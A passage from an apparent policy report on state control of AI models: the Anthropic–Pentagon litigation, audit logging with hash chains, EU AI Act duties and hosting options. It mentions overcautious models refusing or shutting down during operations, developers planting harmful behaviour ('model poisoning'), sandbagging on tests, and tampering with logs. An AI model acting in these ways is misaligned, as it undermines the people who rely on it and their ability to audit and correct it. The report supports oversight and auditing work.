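At a hearing on 24 March, according to S&P Global, Lin asked why a company's questions about how its product is used should make anyone suspect it of building in a kill switch. Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems, and the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute this. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. By August, the government had not said that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

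The Pentagon changed its argument instead. On 17 March Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning", in which a developer secretly trains harmful behaviour into a model before delivering it.

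On 26 March Lin suspended the section 3252 designation, the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit left the section 4713 designation in force while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies but could not take new Pentagon contracts.

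Anthropic made its fullest statement about control in its 22 April brief to the D.C. Circuit. It said that once Claude is running in a classified environment, the company cannot access the model or see how the military uses it, and has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". Axios' *Anthropic* summed this up as having no "kill switch". Anthropic limited the claim to existing arrangements and accepted that it can influence a model's behaviour before deployment.

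The court argument on 19 May centred on that exception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas told the company's lawyer to forget about the real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable." Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas added that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months, since AI would be totally different by then. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

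Katsas and Rao were right that isolating a model does not make it predictable, but this applies to every large language model, including those of the developers that replaced Anthropic.

### Two courts, two results

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the section 3252 designation did not meet the law's definition, which she read as covering secret sabotage rather than open disagreement about contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on a lack of trust in the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

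The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a security risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion by Katsas, who warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

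The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. They also address different dangers. Lin dealt mainly with what Anthropic might do to a model, while the majority warned about what a constrained model might do because of its training. That warning is reasonable as an engineering concern, but the evidence before Lin gives it little support as a finding about Claude. The government's main example of refused prompts in that evidence came from a health agency using the commercial version.

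Critics think the appeals court read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes more kinds of conduct count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

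On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

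Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement that allows the Pentagon to deploy OpenAI's models in its classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Sam Altman later said he was working with the Pentagon to add more guardrails around surveillance. Axios reports that other developers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused.

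The agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that a news site published. He was criticising a rival that had just won business he had lost, but it is still fair to ask what such a layer can do inside a closed network. The answer depends on who runs the layer, which the reported terms do not make clear.

If OpenAI hosts the models or operates the filters, it can refuse requests as they arrive. It would then have more practical power over the Pentagon than Anthropic had, despite accepting a looser contract, and the Pentagon would face the same shut-off risk it accused Anthropic of posing. If the Pentagon or a cloud company runs the filters and OpenAI cannot change them, OpenAI loses its power over how the models are used once it delivers them. In either case, OpenAI employees with security clearances could watch how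 the military used the models. But they would need access to the controls to stop a use, and secrecy rules could prevent them from telling their colleagues what they had seen.

### Which worries isolation removes

The dispute mixed up three worries: that a developer might shut off a model remotely, deliver one with unwanted behaviour built in, or refuse to supply the next version. Isolating the network removes only the first worry.

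An air gap stops a developer from shutting down a model remotely, because the command has no route into the network. An operator with staff inside the network can still stop the machines, and cloud companies run the machines behind the Pentagon's Claude models. To rule out a shutdown from inside the network, a state has to run the machines with its own staff and check the software for a licence that expires on a set date, since a timer works without a connection.

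Behaviour built into a model's weights enters the closed network with them. It may be deliberate sabotage or an ordinary side effect of training, such as refusing requests that mention weapons. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic sabotaged a model. The company's lawyers argue that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, which is a good point about motive but cannot prove that a model is free of sabotage. Side effects are the more likely problem, and isolation can make them worse because the developer does not see the failures and fixes take longer to arrive. The state can protect itself by testing the model on its own tasks and keeping a fallback ready.

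Running a model on an isolated network does not guarantee a state access to new versions. The state can keep using its old copy for years, but that may not be enough, for the reason Katsas gave when he spoke of the model the military will need in three months. Even while the American government was defending the designation in April, it was discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

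The US government can at least threaten an American developer with the Defense Production Act. A foreign government running an American model on a closed network cannot, and it could lose access to the next version if the developer withheld it or the US government blocked its export. It can reduce the damage by negotiating for help with switching suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon such help during the negotiations, but a contractual commitment would protect a customer better than an offer.

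## Audit: who can examine the system and its records

A developer normally holds no record of what its model does on a closed government network, so an auditor there depends on whatever the government has kept. A rented model leaves more records, but several companies may hold them. In either case, the auditor needs complete, unaltered records and the right to see them.

### Reconstructing one decision

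Suppose a claimant applies for housing benefit in March. The agency uses an AI agent that reads her form, searches the official guidance, retrieves her savings balance from a bank-data service and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves. The agency refuses the claim because it puts her savings at €16,400, above the limit of €16,000. She appeals, arguing that half the money is her brother's. The tribunal needs eight kinds of record to check how the agency reached its decision.

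| Record | What it might show in this case | What the tribunal cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights and settings produced the draft | Whether a later test uses the model that refused her |
| System instructions | An order to count joint accounts in full | Whether the mistake was the agency's policy or the model's own |
| Input | A note on her form about her brother | Whether she told the agency that the account was shared |
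| Retrieved documents | Last year's guidance, with a lower limit | Whether the model applied the rule in force in March |
| Tool calls | The question to the bank-data service, and its answer | Whether the €16,400 came from a bank or the model made it up |
| Output | The draft refusal and its stated reason | Whether the caseworker changed the draft |
| Human approval | Who approved the draft, and what was on the screen | Whether an official with the authority to decide did so |
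| Time | When each step happened | Whether a correction from the claimant arrived before the refusal |

If only the supplier holds one of these records, the question beside it cannot be answered until the supplier hands the record over. The agency will usually have the form, the letter and the caseworker's approval. The supplier is more likely to have the exact model version and any hidden instructions it adds. If the agent runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier may also have the only record of the searches and tool calls. The agency could then prove who signed the refusal but not where the €16,400 came from, which is the point in dispute.

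With a full record, an expert can also rerun the case with one thing changed. If the agent recommends refusal in 96 of 100 runs with last year's guidance and in 5 of 100 with the current guidance, the old guidance very probably caused the refusal. This test requires the original model, which the developer may have retired by the time of the appeal. The reason stated in the model's draft is weaker evidence, because a language model's explanation may not describe the calculation that produced its answer.

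The human approval is the easiest item to record badly. A log entry may show that a caseworker clicked "approve" at 10.20 without showing whether she had opened the bank record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss many serious failures, which come from confusion over roles and oversight that nobody really exercises. It would help the tribunal to know that the draft reached the caseworker eight seconds before she approved it, or that she had approved the previous 400 drafts unchanged.

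### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Someone with access to the log might edit it after a complaint. A *hash chain* makes this detectable. It relies on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that remote attestation uses to identify software. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates the hash of each log entry from the entry's content, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

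hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ).

Here H is the hash function, eₙ is the content of entry n, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The benefit claim might produce these three entries. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; real ones of this type have 64.

| n | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.02: bank service reports €16,400 in a joint account | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10.03: model drafts a refusal | 7c1e | a94b |
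| 3 | 10.20: caseworker approves | a94b | 3f08 |

Suppose an administrator now deletes the words "in a joint account" from entry 1. Anyone who recalculates the entry's hash gets, say, 52d9 instead of 7c1e, so the change is obvious. The administrator can overwrite the stored hash with 52d9, but entry 2 still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. Changing that to 52d9 changes entry 2's hash, which then no longer matches the previous hash listed in entry 3.

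An administrator with full access can recalculate the whole chain in a fraction of a second. The rewritten log then passes every internal check, but it ends in a different hash, perhaps b6e3. An auditor can show that somebody has changed the log by comparing this hash with the original, 3f08, but only if they wrote it down on the day.

The copy has to be out of reach of whoever runs the log, who could otherwise change both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the organisation under examination runs the log itself, others still have to trust that organisation. It lists outside timestamping services and transparency logs among the alternatives. A national audit office could also hold the copy. It would receive 64 characters at a time and learn nothing about any claimant. If it collected them once a day, an administrator would have at most a day to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

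This method also gives a state some control over logs stored on a foreign supplier's machines, and it requires few resources. If the state keeps the latest hash at home, the supplier cannot secretly alter the log. The hash does not let the state read the log or prevent the supplier from deleting it.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, because the missing event changes neither the entries nor the latest hash, and every check still succeeds. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a similar logging system and states that it does not aim for completeness.

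It is therefore easier for an auditor to prove that an agent broke a rule than to prove that it never did. One genuine record of a forbidden action is enough to establish a breach if the auditor also has a complete list of the agent's permissions. To rule out breaches, the auditor needs independent records that would have captured any that occurred. In the benefit case, the bank-data service's own list of queries would show whether the agent had looked up accounts that do not appear in the agency's log.

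### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor who can only send questions and read the answers can prove that a fault exists by finding one valid test claim that the system refuses, but correct answers do not rule out rare faults. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results depend on how the evaluator draws out a model's abilities.

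An auditor learns more from each query if they can see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it calculates for every candidate word before it writes one. If a model answers in one word and wrongly refuses a particular claim 2 per cent of the time, an auditor who can read the probabilities sees this after one query. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to send the same claim about 150 times to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one refusal.

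An auditor with full access to the weights can run deeper tests, such as retraining the model to see how it behaves when its guardrails fail, or looking for signs of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

Documents and interviews can establish what the company's people did, including whether they ran the tests the company reports, who approved a release, and whether managers ignored a problem that staff raised.

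Researchers often describe technical access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define grey-box differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records that a deployer of someone else's model typically has. *Expanding External Access* uses it for limited access to the model's internals. A ministry whose contract promises "grey-box access" could get either, so the contract should list what the ministry will be able to examine.

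Brundage and colleagues grade audits of developers by how much confidence they justify:

- At the first of their four levels, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with query access and some internal documents, and take most of the company's statements on trust. They put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.
- At the second, which takes months and costs about $1 million or more, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that customers get the model they examined. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud.
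- The third gives auditors years of access and the authority to examine anything.
- The fourth adds surprise inspections and hardware checks meant to catch even a company set on deceiving them.

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable and expected the second by mid-year. The top two might follow in 2027 with heavy investment. They call the cost figures very uncertain.

Few agencies could spend $1 million examining the model behind one service. Even a perfect audit of the developer would leave out much of what matters to the tribunal, such as the agency's instructions and the state of its guidance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

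### Why test results may not settle the matter

Suppose an auditor tests the benefit agent in January on 2,000 invented claims and it decides 99 per cent of them correctly. The overall rate doesn't show which kinds of claim account for the 20 errors. If 40 of the test claims involve joint accounts and the agent gets 12 of those wrong, its error rate for people like the claimant is 30 per cent. Real claims are also messier than invented ones, with crossed-out figures and notes in the margin.

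The system may also have changed by March, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". The supplier may have changed it, or the agency may have connected a new data service or updated the search index. Parts that work correctly on their own can also produce errors together. If a bank service reports joint accounts in full and the model copies the figures accurately, the savings total will be wrong for anyone who shares an account.

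An auditor may also have tested a different version of the system from the one deployed. Developers run many versions at once, including some built for a single customer with different guardrails. A favourable audit of the public version of Claude would provide little evidence about Claude Gov, the national security version.

An agency should still run tests, because they can find a fault before it harms anyone. But to learn how the agent treats actual claimants, the auditor has to check a random sample of real decisions against their records, which is possible only if the agency has kept those records.

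### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems such as the benefits agent to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system is working.

The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked the result. No such list applies to a benefits agent, so its log could arguably comply without the retrieved guidance or the caseworker's name. An agency that wants the eight records in the table should therefore require them in its contract.

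The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duty to keep logs for at least six months. Article 19, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, puts the same duty on the *provider*, the company or public body that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. Both articles require a period that suits the system's purpose and let other law change the minimum. Six months would be too short for the claimant if the tribunal heard her March case in November. An agency could reasonably read the law as requiring it to keep benefit logs for as long as people can appeal.

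Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. This may leave a gap when a cloud company runs the model but is neither the provider nor the deployer of the benefits system. If that company has the only copy of a log, neither article clearly requires anyone to keep it.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launched a benefits agent in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore operate it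 for more than two and a half years without a duty under the Act to keep logs.

Article 2 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation runs them. Any duty to keep logs for these systems has to come from other law or the state's internal rules. National security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. A system that flags travellers for both an intelligence service and the border police is not used exclusively for national security, so the police use should fall under the Act. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to describe such a system as used only for national security.

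### Rights to inspect

Since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which most government assistants are built on. It can do this to check a developer's compliance with the Act or to investigate serious risks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its demands may include the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions.

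Few ministries could obtain this much by contract, but the power belongs to the Commission and no national government can use it alone. It also concerns the model in general, so the tribunal would not learn from it why one claimant lost her benefit. If the weights are in Virginia, European officials cannot fetch them and have to rely on fines and on their power to keep a model off the European market.

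The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over products in which the same company or corporate group built both the model and the finished system, with exceptions for areas such as policing and the courts. The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve data. A ministry that subscribes to a developer's ready-made assistant may benefit from these powers. If a benefits agency builds its own agent around another company's model, national authorities supervise that agent instead.

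Banks have stronger rights to audit their suppliers than most public bodies do. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology supplier supports one of a bank's critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. These supervisors can inspect a supplier's premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object.

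The AI Act gives public bodies a narrower right. Article 25 requires a company that supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. An agency that builds its own system counts as the provider and can use this right, but only for what compliance requires. A ministry that wants to inspect more freely could copy DORA's clause into its contracts.

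Canada makes the departments that buy software responsible for securing audit rights. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. It required departments using proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases, and to let third parties review it, with safeguards against disclosure. This would serve the tribunal better than the European rules, because the right covers the system that made the decision. However, the directive binds departments and not their suppliers, so the right depends on the contract each department negotiates.

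An inquiry is easier when the state holds the evidence, as it did in Australia's investigation of Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme. Blycha and colleagues cite the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm on a large scale. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year and treated the result as proof of what they had earned each fortnight. A royal commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, reported on it in 2023. Anyone with the income figures could redo the arithmetic. An inquiry into a rented language model would also need the supplier's records, and an Australian summons would have little force if the supplier were in California.

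### Trade secrets, privacy and state secrecy

Suppliers have good reason to be careful with access, since a leaked copy of the weights would let a rival run the model without paying to train it. Claimants have an interest in keeping their bank records from inspectors. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see. A French examiner might need an American licence to study an American developer's model.

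One proposed remedy is to accredit auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a certification programme with specialisms and a body above it that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The hardest problem is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and finding other ways to pay auditors. The Commission's July rules similarly require the experts it appoints to declare their interests. The Commission also looks at their contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

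Secure inspection rooms address the risk of leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms", where a few people read the other side's secrets under strict conditions and take away only their conclusions. A technical version uses sealed hardware so that the developer cannot see the auditor's tests and the auditor cannot copy the model. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems not in production use. The supplier controls most of what an auditor sees there, so the auditor should bring its own tests and choose which records to sample.

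Careful log design can ease the conflict with privacy. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every entry and can reveal one event at a time, so the tribunal could read the claimant's entries without seeing her neighbours'. The system in *aiAuthZ* eventually erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision. An auditor can still verify the chain afterwards and prove that the agency refused a claim on a given day, but not why it did so. The erasure date therefore has to come after the last date for an appeal.

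The state can also impose secrecy. The usual response is to use auditors with security clearances, who can examine a classified system, but the public has to trust their conclusions.

If forty governments rent the same model, one thorough audit could serve them all, and sharing its findings would spread the cost. Banks may already pool their audits of a common supplier under DORA, but they cannot rely indefinitely on pooled results alone for important functions. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI developers publish a redacted summary of the audit and give the full report to their boards and sometimes to regulators. They would also have auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

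A redacted summary would not help the claimant, who needs to know what happened in her own case. A benefits tribunal could instead borrow from the Commission's rules for fining developers. Those rules let a company facing a fine have its outside lawyers and technical experts read other firms' confidential documents, provided they do not pass the contents to the company. The claimant's expert could examine the supplier's settings on similar terms and report only what bears on her claim.

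## Ways of hosting a model and what each costs in capability

A ministry's ability to monitor, stop or audit a model depends largely on who runs the machines it runs on. Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant that reads a patient's file and drafts a summary for the next doctor. A long file may hold 300 pages of letters, test results and prescriptions, and a summary that omits an allergy could kill the patient. The ministry can rent everything from a developer, run everything itself, or choose one of three arrangements in between. More control usually means older models, missing features, higher prices or extra staff.

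### The developer's own service

The ministry's application sends the file over the internet to the developer's machines, which return a summary. New models usually appear here first, with all their features. The ministry buys no AI hardware and needs only enough staff to build the application and check its output.

In return, the developer can change or withdraw the model, and it may keep the files for a time to look for misuse. Customers may also have little choice of location. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU-Region für Claude*, found that Anthropic's direct service stored customers' data only in the United States and processed it either there or anywhere in the world. A European ministry could pay 10 per cent above the standard rate to keep processing in the United States, but it could not restrict processing to Europe. OpenAI offers storage and processing in Europe and Asia, according to Meinhardt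 and colleagues, though American law still applies to the company.

### A foreign cloud with added controls

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. The machines are separate from AWS's other data centres, only EU residents operate them, and the companies that run the cloud are German. AWS owns those companies outright, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives narrower protection from foreign legal orders than a cloud run by a local partner.

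For the health ministry, the main drawback is the limited choice of models. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that in May AWS was still promising to add Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and some *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, from Mistral and OpenAI. Additions can take months. The largest version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In June, AWS's *Gemma 4 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the family for the ordinary Frankfurt region, among others. The sovereign cloud did not get it until September, when 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, described it as the first open-weight family available there. A ministry with its own machines could have run the model nearly six months earlier.

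Gemma 4 also has limits on Bedrock that matter for patient files. According to AWS's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model can take in 256,000 tokens (word fragments), so 300 typed pages would probably fit. But a single request cannot exceed 3.5 megabytes, so if the file consists of scans at 100 kilobytes a page, the application has to split it about every 35 pages. The model also works through only one of Bedrock's entry points, so the ministry should check that Bedrock's log covers that entry point before relying on the log for audits.

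Some products are missing from the sovereign cloud. Amazon promotes its office assistant Quick partly on its audit trails, but Dina (2026) noted in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* that Quick ran in Frankfurt and was not on the sovereign cloud's list of services.

The sovereign cloud also costs more. tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) found common services about 15 per cent more expensive than in Frankfurt, and Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* reports that AWS estimated 10 to 15 per cent. In a smaller comparison, european.cloud found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper but could not explain why. The reason might be a mix-up of currencies, since a terabyte of storage costs €247.58 in the sovereign cloud and $250.88 in Frankfurt. The examples in these comparisons are storage, computing and databases, so the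 premium on AI models may differ.

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced a version of this arrangement in the customer's own building. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines that run Claude. Anthropic has no access to the content, and AWS says its hardware also prevents AWS operators from accessing it. Interested customers include the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras. A health ministry could use this arrangement to run much stronger models than Gemma 4 on its patient files.

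Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, reports that AWS operates the installation and that AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country gets. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available, but access to the Fable models depends on the country. Neither company describes a way to run the installation without a network connection. AWS does not publish the price, and Cornelißen found no independent check of the claim that its operators cannot access the installation. The offer therefore does more to stop a supplier from reading the files than to stop it from withdrawing the model.

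### Foreign technology with a local operator

With S3NS and Bleu, a French company runs the machines that serve the health ministry, using technology from an American supplier (Google for S3NS, Microsoft for Bleu). The supplier's main power over the ministry would therefore be to withhold updates and new models.

The main drawback for the ministry is delay. S3NS was still waiting for Google's AI services in May 2026, and it has to inspect everything it receives. Meinhardt and colleagues write that sovereign versions of American clouds are also more expensive and complicated to operate. The local company also needs engineers who understand another company's software well enough to repair it.

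Outside Europe, the local operator is often a telecoms company. Telconet in Ecuador has installed one of Nvidia's ready-made AI data centres for uses such as urban safety, and Qatar's Ooredoo is building them across the Middle East. Nvidia says some can be ready in as little as 90 days. A health ministry that rented space in one would still have to choose a model to run there. It would also find it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips to another company's, because that can mean rewriting a lot of code.

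### A proprietary model with no outside connection

Google Distributed Cloud can run Google's software on machines in a customer's building that have no network connection to Google. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025. In Malaysia, the local company DNeX operates a disconnected system built on Google's technology. Microsoft and AWS sell similar systems.

The state gets the same control as on any closed network, but such a network is a poor fit for a hospital assistant. Doctors need the assistant at hundreds of sites and patients' files change by the hour, so the ministry would have to extend the network to every hospital or keep importing data into it. The assistant would not have a new drug warning from the medicines regulator until someone imported it.

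New models have to wait for delivery, testing and approval. The ministry pays for the hardware even when few doctors use it, and it needs trusted staff on call day and night. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are, so a buyer should check for remaining connections instead of relying on the product's name.

### An open-weight or domestic model on the state's own machines

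The ministry can also download a model and run it on its own servers. It can then keep one version for years, retrain it on its own medical notes, and let an auditor examine the weights. Some states prefer a domestic developer. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral that lets the ministry's services use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. India's IT ministry chose the company Sarvam to develop a national model, and Nigeria's government worked with the company Awarri on N-ATLAS, an open model for African languages. A domestic developer can still fail or change its terms, but it is subject to the state's courts.

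An auditor can't learn from a model's weights alone how the developer made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Most developers publish less, and none of the 16 notable releases that Mozilla compared included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

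The hardware depends mainly on the size of the model. If a model has N billion weights and each takes up b bytes, the weights alone need

M = N × b

gigabytes of memory. Gemma 4 31B has 30.7 billion weights, so at two bytes each it needs about 61 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte AI chip. A model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight such chips. Compressing the weights to half a byte would make it fit, at some cost in quality. The AI chips that AWS (2026) added to its sovereign cloud in May have 24 gigabytes each, with at most eight to a machine, so a ministry that wanted to install its own model there would be limited to fairly small ones.

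Models that can run on smaller hardware are less capable. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The best model able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below the top.

An eight-chip Nvidia server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). At full power all year it would use about 89,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 161,000 with cooling and other overheads in an ordinary data centre in a hot climate. One ministry could manage that, though it would probably want a second server in case the first failed. A larger national cluster would be harder to sustain. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 chips with evaporative cooling in the United Arab Emirates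 would consume 34.3 million litres of water a year, though immersing the chips in liquid would cut this by 98 per cent. The same cluster would emit about seven times as much carbon dioxide in Bangladesh as in Kenya. These are rough estimates from national averages, but they give poorer countries a reason to prefer small models.

Finding staff may be the hardest part of hosting a model. In a developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers named computing costs, security and compliance, maintenance, and complex deployment as their main difficulties. Only 17 per cent complained that the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, which makes its evidence about the difficulties more persuasive. The survey covered developers in general, and a ministry paying public-sector salaries may find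 it even harder to hire the people it needs.

### Who holds which power over the health assistant

| Arrangement | Who can read the files | Who can monitor use | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Ministry; developer, while it keeps the text | Ministry and developer | Developer | Ministry, developer, US government | Ministry, from its own logs; anything else by contract |
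| Foreign cloud with added controls | Ministry; the supplier says its staff cannot | Ministry; supplier sees usage and sometimes checks for abuse | Supplier and developer | Ministry, supplier, US government | Ministry, from its logs; supplier's systems by contract |
| Local operator, foreign technology | Ministry; operator, unless encryption prevents it | Ministry and local operator | Foreign company writes updates; local operator accepts or refuses them | Ministry and local operator | Ministry and national authorities, but the weights stay closed |
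| Disconnected proprietary model | Authorised staff on the network | The state | Developer makes new versions; the state decides when to install them | The state, and any supplier staff on site | The state, from complete local logs, but not the developer's records |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Authorised ministry staff | Ministry | Ministry, including by retraining | Ministry | Ministry or its auditor, including the weights |

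The table assumes that the ministry keeps proper logs and that the suppliers' security works as described. An American order to the supplier can stop the service directly in the top two rows. With a local operator, such an order would mainly stop updates. The ministry can change the weights itself only in the bottom row, but there it has no supplier to call when a summary goes wrong.

### How far open-weight models trail

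In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days the leading open-weight models were behind closed models on 3 December 2026. For each one, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

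Open-weight models fall another day behind every day until somebody publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Because the gap varies, an average is more useful for planning. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. That gap was equivalent to 8 points on Epoch's own index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

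Other tests show a wider gap. Barry compared models on cybersecurity tasks in October and reported the results in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, puts the gap at eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train for, and suggests that public tests understate it by almost half. But according to the post, researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and poor hosting may lower the scores. Three to four months is a fair estimate for general ability on public tests, and a cautious ministry should allow for twice that on unfamiliar work.

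Few government systems use the newest model anyway. The British trade department's assistant, for instance, was using an eleven-month-old model in February 2025. If g is the gap between open and closed models, d the delay between a model's release and its installation, and u the time between one upgrade and the next, the ministry's model will on average trail the frontier by

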